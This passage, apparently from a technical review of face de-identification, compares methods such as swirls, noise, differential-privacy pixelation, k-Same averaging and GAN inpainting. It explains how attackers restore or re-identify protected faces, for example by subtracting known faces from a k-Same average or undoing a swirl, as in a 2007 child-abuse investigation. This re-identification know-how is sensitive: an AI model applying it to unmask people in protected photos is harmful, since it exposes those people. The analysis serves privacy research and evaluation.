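| Disentangled De-ID | Changes the identity using a password | 18.1% | 74.9% |

The exact order of VisualMixer's pixels cannot have helped the attacker, who trained with a different key. The attack probably worked because pixels never leave their region. Each region keeps its average colour, so the picture still contains a mosaic of the face, with smaller blocks in detailed areas. The restorer could work from that mosaic as it would from any other. This would also explain why a convolutional network succeeded here after failing on block permutation, which moves blocks across the whole picture.

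The attack is cheap to train. Training took 5.2 hours per method on one graphics card, and Kashyap and Ali say a better card rents for about $2.30 an hour. With a gallery of 5,000 people, accuracy fell by about 13%.

Kashyap and Ali report that GAN-Invert averaged 93.6% on the methods in *Fantômas*, against 88.3% for Todt and colleagues' older restorer. But Todt and colleagues reported an average of 49.2% for that restorer over their fifteen methods. Kashyap and Ali do not explain the difference, so this comparison is harder to interpret.

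Kashyap and Ali also offer a proof that a network can reverse any transformation with "bounded distortion" almost perfectly. The proof relies on similar clear images having similar protected images, but covering every face with a black box also meets that condition, and nobody can reverse it. The proof would also need different faces to stay different after protection. Their experiments do not depend on the proof, but they cover only protection settings mild enough for software to judge age, gender, race and emotion correctly about 89% of the time. They found that restoration became unstable when the protected face differed too much from the original.

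### The swirled face

The best-known reversal outside the laboratory involved a distortion that moves pixels without scattering them. A swirl filter rotates each point of the picture around a centre, by an angle that shrinks with distance from it. A point at distance *r* and angle θ moves to

(r, θ + a(r))

where a(r) is the rotation at that distance. Since *r* doesn't change, rotating each point back by a(r) undoes the swirl. The process is not quite exact, because the software has to average neighbouring pixels to fit the rotated picture onto the grid, so the restored face is slightly softer. There is no long key to find either. An investigator needs only the centre, the size and the strength of the swirl, and can adjust them until the face looks right.

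In 2004 German police found several hundred photographs of a man sexually abusing boys. The same photographs were circulating online with a swirl over the man's face. Specialists at the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, reversed the swirl, according to ITU's *Interpol Working with Broadcast Media, Operations VICO and IDent*. INTERPOL (2007) said the result was an identifiable picture, but that police in its 186 member countries still could not find out who he was.

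On 8 October 2007 INTERPOL published the swirled and restored pictures in its first public appeal of this kind. More than 350 people responded. Five of them, on three continents, identified the man as Christopher Paul Neil, who taught English in South Korea. INTERPOL had his name, nationality and passport number within three days, and police in Thailand arrested him on 19 October.

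## Adding noise or covering part of the face

Shuffles and swirls move the pixels of a face but keep them all. Other methods overwrite part of the face or add something on top of it, such as random noise or a second picture. Todt and colleagues tested their restorer, the network trained on pairs of clear and protected pictures, on seven such methods. It reversed one almost completely and made hardly any progress on another, though both come with a mathematical proof of privacy.

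### Bars, noise and overlays

Software applies an eye bar by locating the eyes and turning every pixel in a rectangle over them black. This removes the eyes from the file, so a restorer can only fill in eyes that suit the rest of the face. Todt and colleagues found that parrot recognition, which puts the same bar on the gallery pictures, worked better than restoration. They take this as a sign that missing eyes hinder a recogniser less than wrong ones. The bar still protects identity poorly, as Newton's test showed, because it leaves the nose, mouth and jaw untouched.

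Gaussian noise adds a random number to each colour value of each pixel, drawn from a bell curve around zero whose standard deviation σ sets the strength. Todt and colleagues used σ = 200 on a 0 to 255 scale, which makes a single pixel almost meaningless. But random errors cancel out when an attacker averages many pixels, and the error of an average over *n* pixels is only σ/√n. For a block of 16 × 16 pixels, that is 200/16 = 12.5 grey levels, or about 14 for a mid-grey block once the software has limited values to the range 0 to 255.

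The noisy picture therefore still contains a mosaic of 14 × 14 blocks, with an error of about 14 levels in each. McPherson's network identified 58% of faces from a noise-free mosaic of that size. Todt and colleagues could partly reverse Gaussian noise, and they attribute this to the noise leaving some pixels unchanged. At σ = 200 hardly any pixel keeps its value, so averaging is the better explanation.

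The method k-RTIO covers the face with a semi-transparent layer made from other pictures. To make the layer, it uses a secret key and the photo's identifier to choose several images from a known collection, then shuffles their blocks and combines them. Its designers wanted to disrupt face recognition on photos stored with a cloud service, while letting the owner remove the layer with the key.

A layer of strength *a* turns each pixel into (1 − a) × clear + a × overlay, so every pixel keeps a share of the clear face. Because the layer depends on the identifier, an attacker who works out the layer for one picture cannot simply subtract it from the next. Todt and colleagues still partly reversed k-RTIO without the key. Their restorer was trained on many faces under many such layers, and it probably learnt to separate the smooth structure of a face from the layer's shuffled blocks.

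### Changes that only software notices

Fawkes changes a photograph in ways that people hardly notice but that greatly alter the embedding a recogniser computes. A user "cloaks" photographs before posting them. If a company then builds its recogniser from the cloaked pictures, the recogniser learns a wrong embedding for that user and should fail to match a new, uncloaked photograph.

Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues tested Fawkes at its strongest setting, and ArcFace still matched 98% of the cloaked photographs with the originals. They also tested Fawkes as it was designed to be used, by training a classifier on ArcFace embeddings of cloaked photographs and giving it new uncloaked ones. The classifier identified 63% of them, compared with 83% when the training photographs were also uncloaked. Fawkes produced no output for 28% of the photographs because its face detector missed the face,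 most often in photographs of Asian women and Black men.

They suggest that some versions of ArcFace appeared after Fawkes and may therefore resist it. They also cite Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who found that changes of this kind generally fail against later recognisers. This is a serious weakness for photographs that stay online, since the user cannot change the cloak after posting them. Todt and colleagues also found Fawkes highly reversible, which is unsurprising because it changes the image so little.

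### What differential privacy promises

Researchers developed *differential privacy* for statistical databases, to limit how much a published result can reveal about any one person's record. It applies to methods that involve chance. Suppose A and B are two inputs that count as *neighbours*. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours A and B and every set S of possible outputs,

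Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. If δ = 0 and A and B are equally likely beforehand, an attacker guessing which one an output came from will be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. That is 62% for ε = 0.5, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5.

The guarantee also holds for anything someone computes from the output, so no restorer can break it. When a restorer recovers a face from a method with a valid proof, it has used information that the guarantee did not cover. For pictures, what the guarantee covers depends mainly on which images the designer chose to call neighbours.

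### DP Snow

DP Snow turns randomly chosen pixels grey. Two images are neighbours if they differ in a single pixel. If the method greys half of all pixels, it hides the differing pixel half the time, and the output is then equally likely to have come from either image. Otherwise, the pixel stays visible and reveals which image was used. DP Snow therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.5.

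A δ of 0.5 is very weak even for one pixel, and tests of differential privacy often use values such as 0.00001. The guarantee also weakens quickly as images differ in more pixels. If two images differ in ten pixels, the snow has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of hiding all ten, and images of two different faces differ in thousands.

The greyed pixels are easy to fill in because nearly all of them have an intact neighbour. The chance that the snow has greyed all eight of a pixel's neighbours is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, so in a face of 224 × 224 pixels, only about 100 of the about 25,000 grey pixels lack an intact neighbour. Todt and colleagues replaced each grey pixel with a value interpolated from its intact neighbours. They also applied their general restorer, and identification came close to the level for clear pictures.

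An ordinary recogniser identifies far fewer faces through the snow. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues trained a classifier on ArcFace embeddings of snowy pictures without first filling in the grey pixels, and it identified only 21% of faces. They used different photographs from Todt and colleagues, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a developer who ran only this test would greatly overestimate how well DP Snow protects identity.

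Heavier snow would protect more. With 90% of the pixels grey, 43% of the grey ones have no intact neighbour. But about 5,000 intact pixels remain, as many as in a picture 71 pixels wide, and in Keil's measurements, pictures about 37 pixels wide hold most of the identity. By that rough comparison, about 97% of the pixels would have to be grey before the method began to remove the most useful detail.

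### DP-Pix

Fan (2018), in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, extended the idea to mosaics. DP-Pix pixelates the picture in blocks of b × b pixels, then adds a random number to each block. It treats two images as neighbours if they differ in at most *m* pixels, so it can protect any content that covers at most *m* pixels (*Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning*, 2022).

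The noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|x|/λ), where λ is the *scale*. A pixel can change by at most 255 levels, which moves the average of its block by 255/b². Changing *m* pixels therefore moves all the averages by at most 255m/b² in total, and a total shift of Δ changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most exp(Δ/λ). To keep this factor below e^ε, the scale has to be

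λ = 255m / (b²ε)

For m = 16, b = 16 and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 255 × 16 / (256 × 0.5), or about 32 grey levels. Without the mosaic, the same guarantee would need a scale of 8,160 levels.

An *m* of 16 covers a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, far smaller than an eye in a portrait. To cover two different faces, *m* would have to equal the number of pixels in the whole face.

| Pixels that may differ (*m*) | Example on a 224-pixel face | Noise scale in grey levels |
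|---|---|---|
| 16 | A patch of 4 × 4 pixels | 32 |
| 256 | One block of the mosaic | 510 |
| 1,600 | Roughly one eye | 3,188 |
| 50,176 | The whole picture | 99,960 |

At the last setting, the noise is almost 400 times the difference between black and white. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) gives a version of the formula that also counts the colour channels, which triples the figure for a colour picture.

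At the usual setting, the guarantee gives almost no protection against telling two different people apart. Suppose two portraits, reduced to 14 × 14 blocks, differ by 30 levels in every block. The total difference is 196 × 30 = 5,880 levels, so with a noise scale of 32, one portrait can make an output up to e^184 times as likely as the other. A typical output would be about e^65 times as likely under the right portrait as under the other, so an attacker who had both portraits would practically never pick the wrong one.

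#### How DP-Pix does against attacks

The noise does help in practice, because a real attacker has different photographs of the victim and more than two candidates. *Sanitization of Multimedia Content* (2022), a survey, reports that neural networks re-identified 96.25% of pictures after plain pixelation, 82.5% after DP-Pix with ε = 0.5 and 17.5% with ε = 0.1. McPherson's network also scored 96.25%, on a collection of 40 people. If Fan used the same collection, 17.5% is still seven times the 2.5% expected by chance.

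Todt and colleagues partly reversed DP-Pix, but they tested it with m = 16, b = 12 and ε = 5. By the formula, these settings add noise with a scale of less than 6 levels, so the protected picture was little more than a mosaic of 19 × 19 blocks. Their result shows that a proof does not make weak settings safe, but it is little evidence about how well DP-Pix works with a small ε.

Mahloujifar and colleagues used Gaussian instead of Laplace noise, with a standard deviation of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 grey levels. Their search for a picture that fits the protected one worked as well as it did on a mosaic without noise. The noise made some difference to classifiers they trained on protected digits.

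| Pictures | Blocks | Mosaic alone | Mosaic with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 × 4 | 83.5% | 80.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 × 2 | 51.2% | 47.7% |
| House numbers | 4 × 4 | 55.1% | 49.2% |
| House numbers | 2 × 2 | 23.8% | 12.9% |

They attribute the small gaps to the weak noise, and their bound on the Rényi divergence between two people's noisy mosaics, αW₂²/s², supports this. If the block averages of the two people's pictures differ by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, in each of the 16 blocks, W₂² is at least 16 × 0.1² = 0.16. With α = 2 and a noise standard deviation of s = 0.04, the bound is then at least 200, too high to rule out telling the two people apart. Lowering it to 1 would take a standard deviation of at least 0.57, more than half the range from black to white.

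### DP Samp

DP Samp began as a method for video. Reilly and Fan adapted it to greyscale pictures in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*. Todt and colleagues then extended it to colour. The method sorts the pixels into groups of similar colour, 24 in their test, and counts how many pixels in each group are close to the group's average colour. It uses these counts to divide the total ε among the groups, and each group's share determines how many of its pixels the method picks at random. It keeps these pixels and fills in the rest by interpolation.

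The restorer gained very little on DP Samp. In Todt's comparison of people and software, people did slightly better on this method, but both did badly. The method probably discards enough pixels to lose much of the face, and it already does the interpolation that an attacker would try first.

The differential privacy proof can hardly explain the protection that Todt and colleagues' method gives. They set ε to 25, which lets one input make an output up to 72 billion times as likely as a neighbouring input does. DP Snow, with ε = 0, gave far weaker protection. The two methods define neighbouring inputs and allocate their privacy budgets differently, so their values of ε can't be compared to tell which one hides a face better.

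### What the proofs leave out

Todt and colleagues think the proofs don't address the real problem. DP Snow's proof is about two images that differ in one pixel, whereas an attacker wants to know which of two people is in the picture. They add that differential privacy assumes uncorrelated data, and the pixels of a face are strongly correlated. The definition also holds for correlated data, but hiding one pixel achieves nothing if the pixels next to it reveal its colour. They also say that their own adaptation of the methods to colour may have contributed to the failures.

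These methods provide the guarantees they state. DP-Pix with *m* = 16 hides whether a small mark is present, and its guarantee also covers a face that takes up only 16 pixels in the background of a street scene. A user can raise *m* or lower ε to protect larger faces, but this ruins the picture. *Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation* (2021) calls the usefulness of such pictures "far from satisfactory" because of the noise needed to hide the original.

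*Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality* (Wilson, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2025) measured how DP-Pix affects both identity and expression in photographs of 1,000 celebrities. An ordinary recogniser identified 98% of the clear faces, 22% after weak DP-Pix and 0.3% after strong DP-Pix. Software that reads emotions gave the same answer as on the clear picture 27% of the time after weak DP-Pix and 20% after strong DP-Pix. Random guessing among seven emotions would match about 14% of the time. The weak version therefore made most expressions unreadable to the software but left about one face in five recognisable.

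### Treating two people as neighbours

A guarantee about identity has to make the protected pictures of any two people hard to tell apart. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider this very hard to achieve for published pictures and stricter than necessary. They propose instead that each person's protected pictures should be hard to tell apart from those of at least *N* other people. Whether a method achieves this depends on who the people are, so nobody can prove it for a method in general.

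Wilson and colleagues do treat any two people as neighbours, but they add the randomness to the embedding instead of the pixels. Their method, AvatarLDP, uses a face-swapping model such as SimSwap, which draws a face from two inputs. The original picture supplies the pose, expression and lighting, and an ArcFace embedding supplies the identity. AvatarLDP replaces the person's embedding *x* with a random one, *x′*, of the same length, chosen with a probability proportional to

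exp(ε x · x′)

Here x · x′ is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Small values of ε make all directions almost equally likely. For two people with opposite embeddings, the probabilities can differ by a factor of e^(2ε), so the guarantee is strictly 2ε, not the ε that Wilson and colleagues state.

They ran the method on the same 1,000 celebrities.

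| Embedding given to SimSwap | Faces identified |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 84.5% |
| AvatarLDP, ε = 200 | 54.9% |
| AvatarLDP, ε = 100 | 34.3% |
| AvatarLDP, ε = 10 | 16.2% |
| AvatarLDP, ε = 1 | 14.2% |
| Completely random | 14.5% |

With ε = 1, the new embedding is almost unrelated to the old one, but the recogniser still identified one face in seven. It did just as well when the embedding was completely random, so the identity must have come from the original picture, which the model also takes as input. The proof covers only the embedding. Wilson and colleagues attribute this leak to the model not separating identity cleanly from everything else. When they used a 3D avatar model instead, the recogniser identified 3.9% of 256 people with ε = 1 and 2.0% with random embeddings, while guessing would identify 0.4%.

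An outside test can catch a leak of this kind. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Picture the Epsilon*, also treat any two people as neighbours. They train a classifier to tell two people's protected pictures apart, fix all its settings and then test it on new pictures. If the classifier makes fewer errors than the claimed ε allows, after a margin for chance, the claim is false. Otherwise the question stays open, because a better classifier might succeed. Two simpler formulas they tested for measuring ε are not reliable evidence of a leak, because they gave large values even when the two sets of samples came from exactly the same distribution.

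The test was also tried on FaceFusion, a face-swapping program not claimed to protect privacy. Each face was swapped five times in a row, each time with a new donor. For all 50 pairs of people tested, the classifier could still tell the two people's swapped faces apart. If the test pictures were independent samples, this rules out any ε below 1.7 for the median pair.

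## Averaging the faces of several people

AvatarLDP is designed to make any two people hard to tell apart. An older algorithm, k-Same, has a more modest goal, that a protected picture could show any of *k* people. Newton and colleagues introduced it in 2003 to extend Sweeney's *k-anonymity* to faces. Sweeney had applied k-anonymity to tables of personal records, where every published record has to match at least *k* people.

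### The k-Same algorithm

The algorithm starts from a set of aligned face pictures, one per person, and a chosen value of *k*.

1. Pick any face in the set.
2. Find the *k* faces closest to it, counting the face itself, by the distance that Eigenfaces computes.
3. Average these *k* faces pixel by pixel.
4. Put a copy of the average in place of each of the *k* originals.
5. Take the *k* originals out of the set and start again with the rest.

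When fewer than 2*k* faces remain, the algorithm averages all of them, so no group is smaller than *k*.

With 805 people and *k* = 5, this produces 161 different pictures, each in five identical copies. A recogniser gives the same answer for all five copies, and that answer can be right for only one of them, so it can correctly name at most 161 of the 805 people, or one in five. The limit of 1 in *k* also holds for a network trained on protected faces and for any restorer, because the five files do not differ in any way an attacker could use.

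Averaging similar faces keeps the result close to each original. For one pair of portraits that Newton and colleagues measured, the average differed from each original by about 19 grey levels per pixel, while a black picture differed by about 123. Finding the best groups of faces to average would take too long for a large set, so k-Same forms groups that are good but may not be the best.

They tested the method on sets of 805 portraits with *k* from 2 to 100, and Eigenfaces' recognition rate stayed below 1 in *k*. The rate was within 2% of that limit at *k* = 2, so Eigenfaces nearly always matched the average to one of the two people in it. At *k* = 100 the rate was 63% below the limit, probably because an average of 100 faces looks like nobody in particular. k-Same doesn't hide who is in the group, and Newton and colleagues warn that someone could name all *k* people and act against all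 of them. For example, an employer who knows that one of two colleagues spoke to a journalist could punish both.

### Averaging without ghosts

Newton and colleagues also proposed k-Same-Eigen, which averages the weights that Eigenfaces uses to describe each face, then draws a face from the averaged weights. Because this description is linear, the result is the same as averaging the pixels and then discarding whatever the Eigenfaces patterns cannot express. The pictures are therefore blurrier than those from the pixel version and contain no more information about the person.

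Both versions line the faces up by the eyes and the tip of the nose. Jaws and mouths still fall in slightly different places, so the average shows faint double outlines, known as *ghosting*. In their 2006 paper, Gross and colleagues avoided this with k-Same-M, which describes each face with an *active appearance model*:

shape = s₀ + Σ pᵢ sᵢ  
appearance = A₀ + Σ λᵢ Aᵢ

Here s₀ is an average mesh of points that outlines the face and its features, and A₀ is the average face inside that mesh. The patterns sᵢ and Aᵢ describe how faces vary around those averages. The software adjusts pᵢ and λᵢ until the model's face matches each person's photograph, then averages these numbers over *k* people and draws one face from the result. Averaging two different jaws this way gives a single jaw halfway between them.

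Gross and colleagues protected smiling pictures and compared them with neutral portraits of the same people, from a collection of 249. The recognition rate stayed below 1 in *k* for both k-Same and k-Same-M. Software that classifies expressions did slightly better on k-Same-M than on k-Same, and much better on either than on blurred faces.

Averaging can also change an expression. *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification* (Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, 2005) shows a neutral face that appears to smile at *k* = 5. To address this, the paper introduces k-Same-Select, which sorts the pictures by gender or expression and then runs k-Same within each category. The limit of 1 in *k* still holds, but a rare category may contain too few pictures to form a group.

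*k-Same-Net* (Meden, Emeršič and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network to draw the replacement face. The network has one input for each person in its training set and learns to draw each person from their input. Spreading the signal across the inputs for *k* people produces a blend of them, and further inputs set the expression, gender or age. Those *k* people can come from a separate "proxy gallery", so the blend need not contain the victim at all. In *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, Croft, Sack and Shi point out that the k-Same proof does not cover this extra step, though the step may lower the risk.

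### How k-Same differs from a blur

A blur averages each pixel with its neighbours in the same face, so an attacker who knows the weights has as many equations as unknown pixels. k-Same averages each pixel with the pixels at the same position in other people's faces. With *k* = 3, the attacker has one equation for every three unknown pixels.

Suppose the row (10, 50, 200, 120) belongs to the victim, and the other two people in the group have the rows (22, 41, 181, 130) and (13, 62, 210, 105). The average, in whole numbers, is (15, 51, 197, 118). A great many sets of three rows produce this average, and nothing in it shows which set is right. But an attacker who has the other two rows can subtract them:

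x₁ = k × average − (x₂ + … + x_k)

This gives 3 × (15, 51, 197, 118) − (35, 103, 391, 235) = (10, 50, 200, 119). The last value is one level too low because the software rounded 118.3 to 118.

Multiplying by *k* also multiplies the rounding error. With *k* = 10, an error of up to half a grey level becomes one of up to five, and a typical pixel is off by about three, which looks like faint grain. With *k* = 100, a typical pixel is off by about 29 levels. This error is still far smaller than the Gaussian noise with σ = 200 that Todt and colleagues partly reversed, so even a very large *k* gives little protection against someone who has all the other pictures.

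An attacker who has only some of the pictures can subtract them to get the average of the remaining people. For example, having seven of the nine other pictures in a group of ten reduces *k* from 10 to 3. The pictures must be the ones that went into the average. If the attacker uses other photographs of the same nine people, and each differs from the right one by about 15 levels at a typical pixel, the errors add up to about 45 levels (15 × √9).

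Whoever prepared the set has the exact pictures, and so does everyone else if the organisation earlier published the same collection without protection. An attacker with those pictures can therefore recover a nearly exact face from the same file that gives other attackers no better than a 1 in *k* guess.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires that each person appear only once. In a later book chapter, also called *Face De-Identification*, Gross, Sweeney, Cohn and colleagues (2009) tested k-Same on sets with several pictures of each person. With 203 people showing three expressions each, recognition stayed well above 1 in *k*. With 249 people in five kinds of lighting, it exceeded 1 in *k* at low values of *k*.

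This happens because k-Same groups similar faces, and the closest match to a photograph is often another photograph of the same person. If a group consists of three pictures of one person, k-Same mixes that person's pixels only with each other, as a blur does.

Another problem is that putting a person's pictures into different groups can reveal who they are. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) gives the example of two hospitals in one city that both publish anonymised records. A patient who visited both belongs to a group in each release, and may be the only person in both groups. Croft and colleagues apply this *intersection attack* to faces. Someone might upload the same photograph to two social networks, each of which averages it with different people. If an attacker works out who is in each group of ten and only one name appears in both, the attacker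 has identified the person. Several photographs taken in a row and posted on one site can expose someone in the same way, because a change of pose or light may put them in different groups.

k-Same also needs the whole set of faces in advance. A social network that receives pictures one at a time could collect them until it has enough for a batch, but users expect their pictures to appear at once. It could instead average each new picture with a stored collection of faces. An attacker who knows who is in that collection could then rule those people out, which leaves only the newcomer.

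The figure of 1 in *k* also holds only if everyone in the group is equally likely to be the person pictured. An attacker who recognises the street in the background can discount the members who live on another continent. Newton and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the face, and that clothes, behaviour or companions can still identify someone.

### How k-Same fares against trained networks

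Hao and colleagues tested k-Same with *k* = 10, k-Same-Net, and their own earlier method, UP-GAN, which also generates new faces. The table gives their ResNet50 results, with a blur for comparison. The task in the pair test is to decide whether a protected face and a clear face match, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Protection | Identified, trained on clear pictures | Identified, trained on the same method | Pair test, trained on the same method | Identified after restoration |
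|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Same | 1.2% | 6.3% | 0.66 | 0.5% |
| k-Same-Net | 8.1% | 9.2% | 0.55 | 1.8% |
| UP-GAN | 8.2% | 8.8% | 0.52 | 0.3% |
| Gaussian blur, 35 pixels wide | 0.9% | 79.8% | 0.96 | 36.7% |

Training on k-Same pictures raised accuracy only to 6.3%, below the guaranteed maximum of 10%. Hao and colleagues admit that the guarantee did not strictly apply, because FaceScrub has about 200 pictures of each person. Yet k-Same protected identity better here than on the portraits in the 2009 chapter. Celebrity photographs vary so much in pose and lighting that the most similar pictures probably show different people, whereas portraits taken in one studio session differ mainly in who they show.

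An accuracy of 6.3% is still about 30 times better than chance, so the average carries some information about its members. The scores for k-Same-Net and UP-GAN are harder to explain. Hao and colleagues had both networks draw every face as a white man aged 26, so only the averaged positions of seven points, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, varied with the person. Those positions seem unlikely to be enough to pick the right person out of 530 in 8% of cases. The protected pictures may have kept something from around the face, such as hair.

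Todt and colleagues needed a version of k-Same that could handle several pictures of the same person. They set aside 200 people as a background set and averaged each picture with the *k* − 1 most similar faces from that set, using at most one picture of each background person. Their restorer did not raise identification above 15%, whether the averaging was done on pixels or on Eigenfaces weights.

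This version solves the problem of repeated pictures but gives up the proof, because each protected picture now comes from a single original and no *k* people share an identical file. Protection depends on the attacker not knowing the other faces, which come from the same background set for every picture. An attacker who obtained that set could search for the combination of faces that, when subtracted, leaves a clean portrait.

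An attacker might not even need the background set. If a website uses this method, the attacker can upload a picture x₀, get back its protected version A₀, and compute k × A₀ − x₀, which is the sum of the faces that the site mixed in. If the site mixed the same faces into the victim's picture, subtracting this sum from *k* times the victim's protected picture restores the victim's face. When *k* is small, an attacker could upload many faces similar to the protected one until one is mixed with the same faces, but when *k* is large, two pictures would rarely share every neighbour. Todt and colleagues did not try this attack, so their low scores show only that k-Same withstands a general restorer.

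### Leaving the victim out of the average

Newton and colleagues had already suggested a stronger goal, called *wrong-map*, where the chance of recognising the right person is zero instead of 1 in *k*. One way to approach it is to replace a face with the average of a nearby group that does not include it. Subtracting the group members' pictures would then leave nothing of the victim, because the victim's pixels were never in the average.

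According to Croft and colleagues, a later variant called k-Same-furthest uses faces with very different model parameters to make recognition harder. The variant in *Face DeID with Perfect Privacy Protection* aims to protect people whatever the value of *k*, whereas earlier versions needed a reasonably large *k*.

Croft and colleagues drop k-anonymity. They use a face-generating network similar to k-Same-Net and add Laplace noise to the numbers that represent identity inside it. If two people's numbers are a distance *d* apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise makes one at most e^(εd) times as likely as the other to produce a given face. This limit does not depend on who else is in the set or on what the attacker already knows. Publishing a second protected picture of the same person weakens the limit by adding to the exponent, whereas with k-Same a second picture can narrow a group of ten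 candidates to one. The protection still depends on the choice of ε, and very different faces remain easier to tell apart than similar ones.

Leaving the victim's face out of the average moves the method from obfuscation towards removal. The protected picture then depends on the victim only because the software chooses a group of faces similar to the victim's. That choice can reveal roughly what the victim looks like, and an attacker who knows how the software chooses can rule out people whose faces would have led to a different group.

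## Covering the whole face or generating a new one in the gap

A solid box removes even the faint link to the person pictured that an average of similar faces keeps. Software finds the face and fills a rectangle around it with one fixed colour. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that this leaves nothing in the rectangle to tell people apart.

The proof holds only if the box replaces the pixels. If an editing program stores the box as a separate layer, anyone can delete it and see the face. A tight box also shows the height and width of the face, though both change with the pose. The hair, clothes and background stay in the picture.

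A solid box over the face makes the picture less useful to software that has to find people. Klemp, Rösch and colleagues (2023), in *LDFA*, tested this on 3,765 faces in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes for training self-driving cars. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a face detector scored 0.37 at finding the faces after a mild blur, 0.22 after a mosaic and 0.001 after a solid box.

The harm is smaller when the pictures are used as training data. Klemp and colleagues trained software to outline people in street scenes, and covering faces with boxes lowered its accuracy by 0.7% on pedestrians and 2.6% on riders. Generated faces lowered it by 0.1 to 0.2% on pedestrians and 0.6 to 1.0% on riders.

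### What limits a leak from a generator

An inpainting generator draws a new face in the gap. Like a restorer, it can't pass on more information about the person's identity than its inputs contain, so checking those inputs shows how much could leak.

| Generator | From inside the face | From around the face | Independent of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPrivacy | The positions of the eyes and nose | A square of the picture, plus the positions of the ears and shoulders | Nothing |
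| CIAGAN | The outlines of the jaw and mouth, and the line of the nose | The background, including the forehead | A code that selects the new identity |
| LDFA | Nothing, if the operator blanks the face first | A margin of 32 pixels | Random noise |

### DeepPrivacy

*DeepPrivacy* (Hukkelås, Mester and Lindseth, 2019) generates faces with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces faces, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The method has five steps.

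1. One detector finds a box around each face. Another finds seven points, namely the eyes, ears, nose and shoulders.
2. The software cuts out the smallest square that contains the box and scales it to 128 × 128 pixels.
3. It sets every pixel inside the face box to the same value, 128.
4. The generator receives this blanked square and seven maps, each marking one of the points.
5. It draws a face that fits the surroundings and the points, and the software puts the face into the original picture.

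Hukkelås and colleagues trained the networks on 1.47 million faces from Flickr. They argue that the generator never receives the original face, and that this ensures all privacy-sensitive information is removed. They did not test whether a recogniser could identify the protected faces.

The argument is sound for the pixels inside the box, but the seven points come from the real person. Each point has 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible positions, which take 14 bits to record, so seven points can hold up to 98 bits. Picking one person out of everyone alive takes about 33 bits. Most of the 98 bits describe how the head is turned and tilted, but the distance between the eyes relative to the ears also differs from person to person. The new face has its eyes where the old ones were, so an attacker can measure some of these distances in the finished picture.

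Hukkelås and colleagues measured how well a detector still found the faces in WIDER Face, a set of pictures they had not used for training. On the easiest faces, the detector scored 96.6% on the original pictures, 95.9% after DeepPrivacy and 24.9% after black boxes. DeepPrivacy's score is somewhat inflated because it replaced only 43% of the faces and left the rest unchanged.

### CIAGAN

*CIAGAN* (Maximov, Elezi and Leal-Taixé, 2020) is designed to control which new face the generator draws. It marks *landmarks*, points that trace the features of a face, and keeps only those for the outline of the face, the mouth and the bridge of the nose. It draws these as white lines on a black picture. Leaving out the eyes lets the generator choose their shape and the distance between them, while keeping the mouth preserves expressions such as a smile.

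The generator also receives the picture with the face masked out but the forehead left visible, so that the new skin can match it. The last input is a code for one person in the training set. A third network compares the new face with photographs of that person and steers the generator towards some of the person's characteristics.

Maximov and colleagues tested identification on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a recogniser they trained themselves and with the ready-made FaceNet.

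| Protection | Their own recogniser | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Blur, 9 by 9 | 16.9% | 57.2% |
| Blur, 17 by 17 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Mosaic, 16 by 16 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| CIAGAN | 1.3% | 1.0% |

They put the score for guessing at about 0.3%, so the recognisers identified CIAGAN's faces at three to four times the rate of chance. They identified mosaicked faces no more often than chance, but they had trained only on clear faces, so the test, like other naive recognition tests, may underestimate how identifiable the faces are.

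In one of their control experiments, they gave CIAGAN's generator the whole original face instead of the landmarks, and it scored 1.1%, about the same as the normal version. Either no identity leaked from the input face to the output, or the recogniser could not detect the leak. Because the test gave both designs about the same score, it is weak evidence for blanking the face.

They also used 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and protected one photograph in each pair. FaceNet, set to wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers, accepted 98.6% of the same-person pairs when both photographs were clear. After CIAGAN protected one photograph, FaceNet accepted 3.4% of those pairs, or 1.9% when trained on a different set of faces. The protected pairs still passed roughly 20 to 30 times as often as pairs of strangers, so some likeness survived, perhaps in the forehead, the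 jaw or the sex and skin colour of the new face.

#### Landmarks that identify

Facial landmarks, such as the outline of the jaw, can help identify a person. Maximov and colleagues trained a recogniser on landmarks alone, and it identified 30.5% of people, compared with 70.7% for the same kind of recogniser on full pictures. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% on landmarks extracted from faces protected by CIAGAN. They conclude that CIAGAN uses the landmarks only as a rough guide and blends them with the new identity.

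The 1.9% again comes from a recogniser that had never trained on protected faces. An attacker who trained on them might learn how CIAGAN changes a jaw and correct for it. The landmarks given to CIAGAN can identify three people in ten, so its design alone doesn't guarantee anonymity. An operator who wants a guarantee has to give it fewer landmarks or move them at random.

#### Faces from the training set

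A generator can also reveal a face it memorised in training. Maximov and colleagues found that without the identity code, the network soon did little more than reconstruct its training pictures. If the victim's photographs are among them, the generator may have learnt which face goes with the victim's hair and jaw, and may redraw that face even when it has been removed from the input. Strictly, this adds no information, because the hair and jaw already contained it, but anyone could now recognise the face in the picture.

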